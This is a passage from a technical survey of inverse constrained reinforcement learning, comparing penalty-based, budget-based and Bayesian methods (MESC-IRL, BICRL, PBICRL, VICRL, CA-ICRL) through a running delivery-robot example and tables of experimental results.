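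This evaluation compared the learned zeta with the zeta calculated from the true penalties, and counted a false positive only if the learned value for an unconstrained step was too high by more than a margin. By this measure, with a margin of 0.2, the method almost never added a constraint that didn't exist. But the true zeta of an unconstrained step is always 0.27, so the learner could assign it up to 0.47 without a false positive being counted, and a wider margin can only reduce the count.

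The bigger limitation is that every penalty on the random grids was 50. Both papers illustrate the method with a grid whose constraints have different penalties, but no experiment combined a mild rule with an absolute one, or even used two different penalties. (Learners that also receive a ranking of the demonstrations can recover penalties of differing severity.) A penalty of 50 is also very large on these grids. A straight step reduces the reward by 4 and a diagonal one by about 5.7, so going around a single tile loses only about 3.3 more than crossing it. Under the maximum-entropy model with beta at 1, an agent would cross the tile less than once in a billion billion times. Where actions always worked, the demonstrators hardly ever broke a rule, so their behaviour looked the same as it would under a ban. Where actions could fail, most of their violations must have been accidents.

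The published measures don't test whether the estimated penalties are the right size. False positives depend on zeta, and the divergence measures behaviour, so a learner that estimated the penalty at 20 or 200 could do equally well on both. The experiments show that MESC-IRL can find where the rules are, but not that it can recover how much each one matters, which is the main reason to prefer penalties to bans.

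The 2022 paper counts only false positives. Glazier and colleagues do this because Scobee and Sastry did, and because counting missed constraints can mislead. If several tiles in the top-left corner are off limits but no sensible route goes near them, the demonstrations contain no information about them, and the learner would be penalized for missing constraints it couldn't have found. MESC-IRL also looks for the fewest constraints that explain the demonstrations, so by design it won't mark such tiles as constrained. This justifies not counting those tiles, but not the ones that demonstrators would have crossed without the rule. The 2021 paper did report missed constraints, which became rarer with more demonstrations.

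### Constraint inference with ordinary inverse reinforcement learning

The main difference between MESC-IRL and ordinary IRL is that part of the reward is known. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024) argue in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the neural-network methods that followed Anwar and colleagues' work also need little beyond ordinary IRL.

Those methods nest three problems inside one another. The innermost is to find the best policy under the current reward and costs. Around it, the learner adjusts a multiplier, which is a weight on violations that rises while the policy exceeds its budget. The outermost problem is to find a cost function c under which the expert does better than the policy. All three use the same quantity:

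(expert's total of r − λc) − (policy's total of r − λc)

Here r is the known reward and λ is the multiplier. The multiplier and the cost appear only as a product, so a cost of 1 for the staff room with a multiplier of 5 has the same effect as a cost of 5 with a multiplier of 1. Hugessen and colleagues prove that the learner can drop the multiplier if the set of cost functions it searches is a convex cone, by which they mean that the set contains every non-negative multiple of each cost function in it. A search over costs alone then covers everything that a search over costs and multipliers would. Two nested problems remain, and together they are equivalent to IRL with part of the reward already known.

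The second result is that any solution to a suitably defined IRL problem also solves the constrained problem. It requires rewards and costs to be weighted sums of the same features. The weights are unrestricted and can be negative, so some of the "costs" that the result covers are really bonuses.

The expert's budget also cancels out, because it would be the same for the expert and the policy. The learner therefore recovers the cost function only up to a scale factor and has no estimate of how much violation the expert would accept. This makes the learned cost harder to interpret than in MESC-IRL, where it is meant to measure how much reward the expert would give up to avoid a violation.

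Anwar and colleagues' network violates the cone condition because its outputs stay between 0 and 1. Hugessen and colleagues' simplest version, IRL-Base, also violates it because it clips costs to between 0 and 20, but they expect rescaling the rewards to make up for this. A second version removes the clipping, discourages negative costs without forbidding them, and penalises any cost on the expert's own steps, on the assumption that the expert is safe. IRL-Plus adds two changes that help only when used together: separate networks for estimating long-run reward and long-run cost, and periodic resets of the last layer of the policy and cost networks.

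They tested these versions on five simulated robots from *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a benchmark in which the hidden rule is mostly a limit on how far the robot may go in one direction. They ran every version five times on each robot and measured the reward before the first violation and the share of episodes with at least one violation. They mainly compared the versions with MECL, the benchmark's implementation of Anwar and colleagues' method.

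IRL-Base broke the rule less often than MECL, and the difference was statistically significant on three of four summary statistics. It also tended to earn more reward, though not always significantly. IRL-Plus earned significantly more reward on all four statistics and broke the rule significantly less often on three. The penalty on the expert's own steps accounted for most of the improvement over IRL-Base.

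Hugessen and colleagues' results varied a lot between runs, and on two of the robots the confidence intervals overlapped with MECL's. Their method also used a different algorithm to train the policy, and when they rebuilt MECL with that algorithm, it did worse than the published version. They therefore don't conclude that ordinary IRL is always better, but the experiments do support their narrower claim that the extra level of optimisation isn't necessary for good results. The rules were all yes-or-no limits, so these tests again didn't mix mild and severe rules.

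In another test, 20%, 50% or 80% of the expert trajectories for the HalfCheetah robot contained at least one violation. IRL-Plus and MECL both kept violations near zero. IRL-Plus earned more reward in each case, but the difference was significant only at 20%. An exact imitator of the 80% group would break the rule in four episodes out of five, so faithful imitation can't explain the low violation rates. Hugessen and colleagues don't explain the cause.

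*Lane-Following with Simple ICRL*, a blog post on the same method, describes a trial with a small robot car in a model town. The known reward was speed, and the car had to learn from a controller's demonstrations to stay in the right-hand lane. In simulation, a policy trained on a hand-designed reward and one trained on a reward learned entirely from the demonstrations both stayed in the lane but hardly moved. A policy trained only for speed drove well but often left the lane. Adding the learned penalty to the speed reward kept the car moving and, on a large loop, nearly doubled its time in the lane compared with training for speed alone. The car still left the lane at times, as one would expect when a finite penalty competes with a reward for speed. The best simulated policy also managed a few laps of a real loop.

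*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* addresses the same tension between caution and reward. It criticises methods that multiply safety scores along a trajectory, because one unfamiliar step can make the whole trajectory look forbidden. Its algorithm, SafeQIL, penalises each step separately, so the agent still has a reason to return to safety after a bad step. In states that look like the demonstrated ones, the agent receives the task reward. In unfamiliar states, SafeQIL replaces the task reward with the logarithm of the estimated probability that the state belongs among the demonstrated ones, which is zero or negative. MESC-IRL would instead subtract the penalty from the task reward. Later reward can still outweigh SafeQIL's penalty.

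### One penalty for several tasks

According to *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023), penalties have limits. In some constrained tasks, every reward IRL could infer from the expert also makes some unsafe policy optimal. There may also be no single penalty that works for two different rewards, even if the learner knows both.

The delivery robot shows both problems if the staff choose perfectly within a budget that allows the room in 5% of runs. For ordinary parcels, as before, a penalty of 2 makes that mixture optimal, but it makes every other mixture optimal too. For medicine with a gain of 10, the staff would still use the room in 5% of runs, but the penalty would have to be exactly 10. Imperfect demonstrators remove the first problem, since under the maximum-entropy model with beta at 1, a penalty of 4.9 produces a rate of 5% and no other. The second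 problem remains, because the medicine runs would require a penalty of about 12.9.

Hugessen and colleagues respond that the learned function still works as a constraint. A designer can put it into a new constrained task and let training find a new multiplier for it. This keeps the information about which steps are penalized but discards how heavily the penalty weighed against the reward. Someone would also have to choose a budget for the new task, because the method never learned one.

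In *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) replied to Hugessen and colleagues by comparing a learned reward correction with a separately learned cost function. The correction only has to make the expert's policy optimal, while the cost function must also assign a cost to every action that would have earned more reward than the expert's, and identifying those actions takes extra data. Yue and colleagues' upper bound on the number of samples is larger for the cost function by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. This factor is 10,000 at γ = 0.99, but it compares worst-case guarantees and doesn't predict how much data either method needs in practice.

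The correction also has a disadvantage. Yue and colleagues show that a change in the reward or in how the environment behaves can offset it, so that the best policy in the new environment is unsafe. For example, if the gain rises to 10, it outweighs a penalty of 4.9 on the staff room. The learner has recovered the staff's rule correctly if they would use the room for urgent medicine, but if they wouldn't, it has treated an absolute rule as tradeable.

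## Rules as limits on average cost

Some rules allow occasional violations but limit the total. The people in the staff-only room might accept the delivery robot coming through in one run out of a hundred, but complain if it came through every day. The staff who drive the robot would then take the short route only occasionally. Researchers model such rules with a cost function and a budget, as in a constrained Markov decision process, and the learner has to work out what the demonstrators were limiting.

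### Learning the cost function in two alternating steps

The method of Gaurav and colleagues starts with a known reward, a set of demonstrations and a budget the researcher chooses beforehand. The cost function is unknown, so a neural network represents it by giving each state and action a cost between 0 and 1.

The method starts with an empty list of policies and alternates between two steps. The policy step finds the policy with the highest expected reward among those that stay within the budget under the current cost function, and adds it to the list. The cost step changes the cost function to maximize the lowest average cost of any policy on the list, while keeping the average cost of the demonstrations within the budget.

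Suppose the staff use the room in 5% of runs and the budget is 0.05. At first nothing has a cost, so the first policy always takes the short route. The cost step then raises the room's cost to 1, where the staff's average cost reaches the budget. The next policy must keep its average cost within 0.05, so it uses the room in 5% of runs, as the staff do. Any further change to the costs that put this policy over budget would also put the staff over budget, so the process stops.

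Gaurav and colleagues prove that the process ends with a policy that produces the same trajectories as the demonstrator's. They assume that there are finitely many policies and that no other policy has the same expected reward as the demonstrator's. The second assumption is strong. If the staff always take the detour, for example, their reward is −6, but going through the room in seven runs out of eight and the basement in the other also averages −6.

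The proof also shows that matching the demonstrator's behaviour reveals little about the rule. It uses a cost function proportional to the reward, which amounts to a rule against earning more than the demonstrator. This rule explains the behaviour of any demonstrator who could have earned more, whatever their real reason for not doing so. Gaurav and colleagues accept that their method may not find the true cost function.

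Their working version of the cost step raises the average cost of a mixture of the policies on the list, which is easier to compute but loses the guarantee. A fixed weight of 15 penalises any amount by which the demonstrations exceed the budget. A weight that adjusted itself during training oscillated, and more of the demonstrations ended up violating the learned rule. The mixture gives more weight to runs that are unlike the demonstrations, because otherwise the network has to both raise and lower the cost of the same states, but this helped only slightly.

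### Where the budget comes from

Gaurav and colleagues argue that fixing the budget in advance doesn't limit which rules can be learned, because multiplying the costs and the budget by the same number leaves the rule unchanged. A cost of 1 for the room with a budget of 0.05 gives the same rule as a cost of 10 with a budget of 0.5. They note that this requires the learned cost function to be able to take any value, but their network's outputs can't exceed 1.

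If the robot's budget were 0.5 and each route counted as a single step, the network couldn't raise the room's cost to 10. It could still reproduce the staff's behaviour by giving the room a cost of 1 and the detour a cost of about 0.47, but it would then be treating a route that breaks no rule as costly. Gaurav and colleagues found this kind of error on two grids. When they raised the budget from 0.99 to 2.99 and 5.99, the network gave high costs to more of the grid, and its error increased.

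Later work still leaves this choice to the user. For example, the user sets the cost threshold in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025), which presents a method for learning safety limits for controllers.

### Tests on grids, robots and motorways

Gaurav and colleagues tested the method on two 7-by-7 grids, two tasks in which a cart balances a pole, and two simulated robots. They trained demonstrators with the true cost function, gave the learner 50 runs and repeated each test five times. The "hard-constraint" method in the table is Anwar and colleagues' network. The "imitation" method trains a classifier to tell the demonstrators' steps from the learner's.

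The cost error is the average squared difference between the true and learned costs, so an error of 0.04 could mean being off by 0.2 everywhere, or off by 1 in 4% of cases and correct in the rest. The behaviour distance measures how much of the learner's pattern of visits would have to move, and how far, to match the demonstrators'. Lower values are better for both measures.

| Task | Cost error: imitation | Cost error: hard constraint | Cost error: budget | Behaviour distance: imitation | Behaviour distance: hard constraint | Behaviour distance: budget |
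|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid A | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 1.76 | 1.73 | 0.36 |
| Grid B | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 1.29 | 2.15 | 1.26 |
| Pole, stay right | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 1.80 | 12.32 | 1.63 |
| Pole, stay in the middle | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 7.23 | 13.21 | 3.04 |
| Ant | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.07 | 8.02 | 9.50 | 6.84 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 14.38 | 7.50 | 10.16 |

The budget method recovered the cost function best on all six tasks. Its advantage in matching behaviour is less clear. On Grid B the advantage is much smaller than the variation between runs, and on HalfCheetah the hard-constraint method matched behaviour more closely, even though its cost error was seven times as large. Gaurav and colleagues attribute this to their policy training, which failed to find the best policy under the learned costs.

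The comparison also favours Gaurav and colleagues' method because its learner used the budget that the demonstrators had kept to. For the pole and robot tasks, they chose this budget by trying two values. The hard-constraint method had a budget of zero, which no policy could meet in the pole tasks because the cart sometimes starts in a forbidden position. This probably explains part of that method's poor results there. Such starts are also a good argument for budgets, since a ban can't describe a task that begins with a violation. The budget of 50 in the first pole task lets the cart spend about the first 69 of its 200 steps in the forbidden region.

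On the grids, Gaurav and colleagues chose a budget of 0.99 to rule out every forbidden cell, because entering one has a cost of 1. This works only if every run is the same, because the budget limits the average cost. A policy that crossed one forbidden cell in 99 runs out of 100 would still satisfy the budget.

They also made Grid A slippery, so that some moves went in a random direction. The cost error fell from 0.08 to 0.02 when 10% of moves slipped, because the demonstrations covered more of the grid, but rose back to 0.08 at 50%. The behaviour distance grew steadily, from 0.36 to 1.29. A budget can allow for both accidental and permitted violations, but it doesn't distinguish between them.

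Gaurav and colleagues ran a test on real driving with about 100 car trajectories from HighD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. The network received only a car's speed and its distance to the car in front. It learned that a car at 72 km/h should keep 60 to 80 metres away, and a car at nearly 144 km/h should keep 125 to 150 metres away. This rule is plausible, but nobody knows the true one. The researchers also wrote the reward themselves to describe what drivers want, so the gap could reflect a preference for relaxed driving rather than a rule.

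A second motorway test used about 1,000 lane changes with no other cars nearby. Under the learned rule, a car far from its target lane must move towards it, while a car close to the lane may move either way. The other two methods found no sensible rule. But moving towards the target lane is part of any lane change, so this is weak evidence that the method found a separate constraint.

### Environments with random outcomes

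Budgets are most useful when outcomes are uncertain, but the ordinary maximum-entropy model is least reliable in those cases. According to *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), the model rewards randomness that comes from the environment, so it can favour policies that lead to unpredictable states.

Suppose the robot can reach the lift through an empty corridor or through a crowded one, where people push it onto one of eight equally likely paths. All the routes have the same reward. A model that maximises the randomness of whole trajectories predicts that staff will choose the crowded corridor eight times out of nine, because more paths are possible there. If staff choose it only half the time, the learner may infer a rule against crowds that doesn't exist.

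The maximum causal entropy model counts only the randomness in the demonstrator's own choices, so it predicts an even split. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) recommends this model for random environments because it uses only what the agent knows when it acts.

*Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Baert, Mazzaglia and colleagues, 2023) builds a constraint learner on this model. Like Glazier and colleagues' method, the learner adjusts a penalty weight for each feature until the policy meets that feature as often, on average, as the demonstrators do. It also resets any negative weight to zero, so the policy gets no bonus for taking a harmless route such as the detour. In complicated tasks, a neural network supplies the features.

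This method uses the demonstrators' average as the budget, so it doesn't need to estimate one separately. If the staff use the room in 5% of runs and the room is the only feature, its weight settles at about 4.9, the same as in Glazier and colleagues' method.

Baert and colleagues also include a tolerance for the difference between the policy and the demonstrators, and set it to zero in every experiment. They use the same symbol for the budget of a constrained Markov decision process, where zero means a ban, but in their learning objective zero only requires the policy to match the demonstrators, who may have broken the rule. As they write the update, a positive tolerance would push the policy below the demonstrators' violation rate instead of allowing it to go above. In the 2025 journal version, they say that the method supports average limits in theory, but that all their experiments used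 hard constraints.

Those experiments do support the method's handling of randomness. On a grid where the environment sometimes replaced the agent's move with a random one, more randomness reduced the reward and increased violations only slightly. Two methods based on ordinary maximum entropy performed much worse. With the best setting, three of the five simulated robots had no violations, while the swimmer had a violation rate of 0.2% and the pendulum 11%. The results depend heavily on how much weight the method gives to randomness in the agent's own actions, since reducing that weight tenfold raised the swimmer's rate to 33%.

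The method also did much better than the competing methods on a motorway task with a limit on speed or on distance to other cars. Some cars broke the limit at the start, so even an agent trained on the true rule couldn't avoid every violation.

### A fixed rate or a fixed price

A budget and a penalty are closely related within a single task. Liu and colleagues show that a budgeted problem can be rewritten as an ordinary one by subtracting the cost, multiplied by the right number, from the reward. This number is the price that the budget implies. For the robot, with g as the gain from violation and beta at 1, a penalty w makes the staff use the room with probability 1/(1 + exp(w − g)). Setting this equal to a violation rate q gives

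w = g + ln((1 − q)/q)

For a limit of 1%, the last term is the natural logarithm of 99, or about 4.6. The penalty that enforces the limit is therefore 6.6 when the gain is 2 and 12.6 when the gain is 8. The table compares this limit with a fixed penalty of 6.6.

| Gain from violation | Violations with no rule | Price implied by a 1% limit | Violations under a penalty of 6.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 4.6 | 0.14% |
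| 2 | 88% | 6.6 | 1% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 9.6 | 17% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 12.6 | 80% |

When the gain from a violation changes, the violation rate stays fixed under a budget, with a different implied penalty, but changes under a fixed penalty. Someone who watched only ordinary deliveries, with a gain of 2, would see a 1% violation rate either way. Deliveries with a gain of 8 would distinguish a budget from a penalty, because staff with a budget would still use the room in 1% of runs, while staff with a penalty would use it in 80%.

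The implied price also depends on beta, which measures how closely demonstrators follow the reward. The logarithm is divided by beta, so at beta = 5 the two prices fall to 2.9 and 8.9. The price can't fall below zero. If going through the room were worse than the detour by 6, then at beta = 1 the staff would use it in only 0.25% of runs even without the limit, so the 1% limit would have no effect and the price would be zero.

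### Which violations an average permits

One objection to budgets is that they limit average cost without specifying which violations are acceptable. If all deliveries are alike, a robot with a 1% budget goes through the room in one run out of a hundred, chosen at random, and there is no reason for choosing that run over another. Liu and colleagues note that a budget also permits steps with a cost far above the limit if they are unlikely enough. A budget of 0.01 would allow a collision with a cost of 1,000 once in 100,000 runs.

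The objection is weaker when deliveries differ and share one budget. Suppose half the runs have a gain of 2, the other half have a gain of 8, and the 1% limit covers all runs together. The same penalty, about 11.9, applies to every run. The staff use the room in 2% of the high-gain runs and in about one in 20,000 of the others. With a shared budget, violations therefore happen mostly where they gain the most, which is sensible if the reward reflects what would justify breaking the rule.

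Gaurav and colleagues suggest that a limit that holds with at least a given probability may be preferable to a limit on the average. But such a limit doesn't restrict how far the remaining runs exceed it. For example, a policy that uses 2 units of energy in 95% of runs and 100 units in the rest stays within a limit of 3 units with 95% probability, but averages 6.9 units.

Defenders of budgets can reply that some real rules limit averages. Under a limit on the average emissions of a manufacturer's cars, the manufacturer can sell some cars above the limit if others are below it, without justifying any individual car. An average-speed limit on a stretch of road similarly lets a driver go faster for part of the way, but every trip has to comply. The budget of a constrained Markov decision process also averages across trips, so a slow trip can offset a fast one. The emissions rule is closer to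 this kind of budget.

The hidden rules in Gaurav and colleagues' simulated tasks were places or moves to avoid, with an allowance added, so the experiments don't test whether the method can recover a rule that is naturally an average.

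## Rules as hypotheses held with a probability

The methods described so far each produce one answer, such as a ban on the staff-only room or a penalty of 4.9 for entering it. That answer can look the same whether the learner saw twenty runs or twenty thousand. Other methods treat each possible rule as a hypothesis and compute its probability. The learner starts with a prior, the probability it gives a rule before seeing any demonstrations. Bayes' rule turns this into a posterior, the probability after seeing them.

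Suppose the delivery robot has only two hypotheses, that the room is forbidden or that there is no rule. If the room is forbidden, the staff take the detour every time. If there is no rule, the maximum-entropy model with beta at 1 predicts a detour in 11.9% of runs. Each detour is therefore 8.4 times as likely under a ban, so it multiplies the odds of a ban by 8.4, and three detours multiply them by about 590. With a prior of 1%, the odds of a ban rise from 1 to 99 to about 6 to 1 after three detours, a probability of 86%.

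| Prior probability of a ban | After 1 detour | After 3 detours | After 5 detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 37% | 97.7% |
| 1% | 7.8% | 86% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 48% | 98.5% | 99.98% |

After one detour, Scobee and Sastry's learner would ban the room, whereas a learner that starts with a 1% prior probability of a ban would raise it to only 7.8%. Someone has to choose the prior, and the choice still matters a lot after three detours but much less after five.

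Probabilities also deal better with the basement route, which nobody uses. Even without a ban, staff would take it only about once in ten million runs, so ten runs that avoid it barely change the probability of a ban. A method that outputs a list of bans has to either include the basement or leave it out, and leaving it out makes the basement look as safe as the detour, which staff have used ten times.

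These figures depend on the model of the demonstrators. If the staff follow the reward less closely, with beta at 0.5, three detours raise a prior of 1% to only 34%, while with beta at 2 they raise it to 99.9%. The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent. If one member of staff drove all three and always goes the long way out of habit, the runs are closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

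### Confidence in a single rule

Stocking, McPherson and colleagues (2021), in *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference*, give a general formula for this calculation. If N independent runs all keep a rule, then

P(rule | N runs) = P(rule) / (P(rule) + (1 − Φ)^N × (1 − P(rule)))

Here P(rule) is the prior and Φ is the share of runs that would break the rule if it didn't exist, which is 88% for the room. Scobee and Sastry's search already calculates Φ for every candidate, so the confidence takes almost no extra computation. (The paper prints a minus sign in the denominator where Bayes' rule requires a plus. With the minus, three detours would give a probability of 120%.)

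Unlike Scobee and Sastry's stopping rule, this formula takes account of the number of runs. If the route through the room had a reward of −9, their learner would never ban the room. The formula, however, would raise the probability of a ban from a prior of 1% to 95% after about 156 runs that avoided the room.

Stocking and colleagues assume that either there is no constraint or the constraint is the one the search found, which can make the learner overconfident. If the only way into the staff room is through a small lobby, banning the lobby removes the same route as banning the room, so the formula gives 86% to whichever one the search picks. If each had a prior of 1% and at most one could be forbidden, the correct probability after three detours would be 46% for each. They acknowledge that calculating the probabilities of all possible constraints quickly becomes intractable, and leave it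 to future work. With 100 candidate regions, there are more than 10^30 possible sets.

Their paper mainly aims to apply Scobee and Sastry's search to systems that move continuously. They divide a pendulum's states, defined by its angle and speed, into cells. From the centre of each cell, they simulate each action for a fixed time and record where the pendulum ends up and which candidate forbidden regions it crosses. The candidates should be about equal in size, because a larger region can explain more of a demonstrator's odd choices and so tends to look more likely. With 100 candidates and a suitable time step, the true forbidden region was among the five most likely after nine demonstrations.

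They also tried a pendulum whose length can change, which other researchers use to model a person standing up from a chair. The hope is to infer which movements a patient with lower back pain is avoiding, since treating the wrong problem can lead to unnecessary surgery. After five simulated demonstrations, the two likeliest regions matched the true one closely. A doctor would want to know how confident to be, but the tests only ranked the candidates. The tests don't show whether rules to which the formula gives 86% exist 86% of the time.

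### Sampling from many possible rules

A learner can sample sets of rules instead of listing them all. *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown, 2022) does this with a method called BICRL (Bayesian Inverse Constraint Reinforcement Learning). According to Liu and colleagues, each BICRL hypothesis marks every state as forbidden or allowed and includes a number, λ, for the weight on violations. A grid with 81 tiles can be marked in about 2.4 × 10^24 ways, not counting the choice of λ.

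BICRL samples hypotheses by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). A simple MCMC sampler starts with any hypothesis and proposes a small change, such as switching one tile from allowed to forbidden. If the new hypothesis is more probable given the demonstrations, the sampler moves to it. If it is half as probable, the sampler moves with probability one half. After many steps, the share of steps the sampler has spent on a hypothesis approximates its posterior probability. If a tile is forbidden in 860 of 1,000 samples, the probability that it is forbidden is about 86%.

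According to Papadimitriou and colleagues, one advantage of BICRL over earlier methods is that it can learn from partial trajectories and even from unconnected pairs of states and actions. Scobee and Sastry's formula instead gives a probability to a whole route. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning usually avoids the need for whole routes by scoring each choice separately. For each hypothesis, the learner calculates the long-run value of every action in a state and gives each action a probability proportional to exp(beta × value). A camera at the junction outside the staff room would provide usable evidence even if it recorded only which way the robot turned.

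The values change with the hypothesis, so the learner has to solve the task again whenever the sampler changes a rule. A hierarchical version of BICRL reduces this computation by inferring constraints in parts of the environment and then combining them. Liu and colleagues say that sampling whole constraint sets is intractable when states are continuous, so most tests of BICRL have used discrete states. Papadimitriou and colleagues report that, on the tasks they tried, BICRL inferred constraints more accurately and produced safer policies than earlier methods.

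BICRL also uses the posterior from one round as the prior for the next. This is sound if every round uses new demonstrations. Reusing the same three detours would count them twice and raise the probability from 86% to 99.97%.

Papadimitriou and colleagues propose two uses for the posterior. The first is active learning, in which the learner chooses which demonstrations to ask for. It could ask the staff to start the robot beside the staff room's door, where avoiding the room loses more reward. If breaking the rule there gained 5 instead of 2, one detour would raise the probability of a ban from 1% to 60%. The second use is robust policy optimisation, which plans for several plausible rules instead of only the most likely one. A learner that gave a ban a probability of 40% and planned only for the most likely hypothesis would send the robot through the room, while a robust planner could still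 avoid it.

BICRL seems to use one penalty for all its constraints, since Liu and colleagues describe it with a single λ. *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (Papadimitriou and Brown, 2024) states that earlier methods, including BICRL, cannot infer constraints "of varying magnitude". If so, BICRL can represent uncertainty about whether a tile is forbidden and how large the penalty is, but it can't represent a mild rule on one tile and a severe rule on another.

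### Learning severity from ranked demonstrations

Papadimitriou and Brown want to represent how much constraints differ in importance. In their example, avoiding pedestrians matters far more to a self-driving car than avoiding tree branches. Their method, PBICRL (Preference-Based Bayesian Inverse Constraint Reinforcement Learning), gives each feature a yes-or-no indicator for whether it is a constraint and a separate penalty weight. The penalty lowers the known reward only if the indicator is "yes".

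PBICRL also needs a different kind of evidence. A person sorts demonstrations of mixed quality into groups, from best to worst, and the learner looks for penalties that explain the sorting. This takes much less effort than comparing every pair. Three groups of 60 demonstrations each produce 10,800 comparisons, because each demonstration in a group counts as better than every demonstration in the groups below it.

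The learner scores these comparisons with a modified version of the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of choices between two options:

P(i preferred to j) = exp(beta × R_i − m) / (exp(beta × R_i − m) + exp(beta × R_j))

Here R_i is the average reward per step in demonstration i, after penalties, and m is a margin set for each pair of groups. With m at zero, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, which can learn that one group is better than another but not by how much. If beta is 1 and two demonstrations differ in average reward by 2.9, the ordinary model gives the person's ranking a probability of 95%, so there is little reason to widen the gap. With a margin of 2.9, the probability is only 50%, and it reaches 95% only when the gap is 5.8. A larger margin pushes the learner towards heavier penalties on whatever distinguishes the worse group.

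The sampler changes one feature at a time, either switching its indicator or adjusting its weight, and recalculates the probability of the rankings. It doesn't have to find a new policy each time, because the reward of an existing demonstration is a simple sum. PBICRL returns only the single most probable set of indicators and weights, although Papadimitriou and Brown suggest that later work could use the full posterior for active learning and safer policies.

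In the first test, a point moved across a plane towards a goal, past an orange region with a true penalty of 10 and a red region with a true penalty of 100. The learner received 60 good, 60 bad and 60 very bad demonstrations. With every margin at zero, PBICRL identified both constraints and came close to their true weights. A similar method without the yes-or-no indicators also gave weight to features that had no penalty. Papadimitriou and Brown then used the fact that the gap between the bad and very bad groups was about four times the gap between the good and bad groups. They tried several sets of margins and kept those that reproduced this ratio, which made the inferred weights noticeably more accurate.

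They also tested a simulated robot arm with penalties of 20 and 100, where the gaps between groups were about equal. Two simulated walking robots each had one hidden line they were not to cross, with a penalty of 50 for the HalfCheetah and 100 for the Ant. PBICRL also had to infer the line's position, and Papadimitriou and Brown compared it with the method of Gaurav and colleagues.

| Robot | Hidden line at | Squared error in position, Gaurav and colleagues | Squared error in position, PBICRL | Seconds, Gaurav and colleagues | Seconds, PBICRL |
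|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 8 | 69.7 | 0.07 | 20,650 | 3,298 |
| Ant | 10 | 103.4 | 0.20 | 22,703 | 3,165 |

The errors for Gaurav and colleagues' method mean that it missed the line by about 8 and 10 units, because it placed the limit close to where the robots started. PBICRL was also six to seven times as fast, which Papadimitriou and Brown round up to an order of magnitude. But PBICRL had much more information to learn from. It received 100 good runs and 100 bad ones, labeled as such, while the other method received 200 good runs, some of which broke the rule but weren't marked as doing so.

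In these tests, the learner estimates how serious a rule is from the person's judgements. It is told from the start which runs are bad, whereas the other methods must infer this from what demonstrators avoid. Papadimitriou and Brown assumed the feedback about margins rather than collecting it from people, and their ratio of four matches the true rewards in the simulation. The tests therefore show that accurate feedback can improve the estimates, but not that people can provide it.

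Rankings can still provide information that good behaviour alone cannot. Suppose a supervisor ranks the robot's three routes by total reward, with the detour (−6) first, the short route (−4 minus the penalty) second and the basement (−20) last. The penalty must then lie between 2 and 16. Watching staff who always choose the best route would never reveal the upper limit, because they would never have to choose between the room and the basement.

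Sorting runs into good and bad gives less information. If the good runs never break a rule and the bad runs always do, a larger penalty always fits the rankings slightly better, so the rankings give a rough minimum for the penalty but no maximum. Telling the learner that one gap between runs is four times another fixes the ratios between penalties but not their overall size.

### Uncertainty in continuous tasks

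BICRL works only with a finite set of states, and PBICRL needs someone to supply the features or the general form of the constraint. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* introduces VICRL, a variational method that uses a neural network and works with continuous states. For each state and action, the network outputs a distribution over φ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how far the action should be allowed. The cost of the action is 1 − φ.

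VICRL uses a Beta distribution for φ, which covers the numbers from 0 to 1 and has two positive parameters. With both parameters at 1, every value of φ is equally likely. With both at 50, φ is almost certainly close to a half. The average is a half in each case, so a method that learned only the average would treat them as the same. The spread is meant to capture the uncertainty from having too few demonstrations.

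"Variational" means that the learner doesn't calculate the exact posterior, which is intractable here, but looks for the closest approximation within a simpler family. It does this by maximising

average log-probability of the demonstrations − KL(approximation, prior)

The first term is higher when the constraints explain the demonstrations better. The second, the KL divergence, grows as the approximation moves away from the prior. Like Anwar and colleagues' regulariser, it discourages the network from forbidding too much, but it also controls how widely φ varies.

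The approximation treats each state and action separately, so it can give the lobby and the staff room each a φ centred on a half, but it can't express that exactly one of them is forbidden. BICRL's samples can express this because each is a complete list of rules.

### Asking for a level of confidence

Subramanian, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, object that earlier methods average a distribution over constraints into a single constraint, which isn't guaranteed to be as strict as the true one. In their method, CA-ICRL, the user chooses a confidence level, and the learner aims to find the loosest constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with that level of confidence. On a motorway, this would be the shortest gap between cars that is, with 90% confidence, at least as long as the gap needed.

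They interpret φ as the fraction of people who would judge a whole trajectory safe. The exact fraction is unknown, so the learner represents it with a Beta distribution, as VICRL does for single steps. At 90% confidence, the learner uses the distribution's 10th percentile, which the true fraction has a 90% chance of exceeding. This value replaces the output of Anwar and colleagues' network in the maximum-entropy formula, and training still alternates between improving the policy and updating the constraint.

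The network compares each new trajectory with every demonstration and outputs two numbers between 0 and 1 each time, one added to a "safe" total and the other to an "unsafe" total. These totals set the two parameters of the Beta distribution. The table shows what would happen in the simplest case, where some demonstrations each add 1 to the "safe" total and nothing is added to the "unsafe" total.

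| Full votes for "safe" | Average of φ | φ at 70% confidence | φ at 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.32 |
| 8 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

When there is little evidence, a learner that requires high confidence treats a trajectory as far riskier than its average estimate suggests. As evidence accumulates, the cautious estimate rises towards the average and the constraint loosens.

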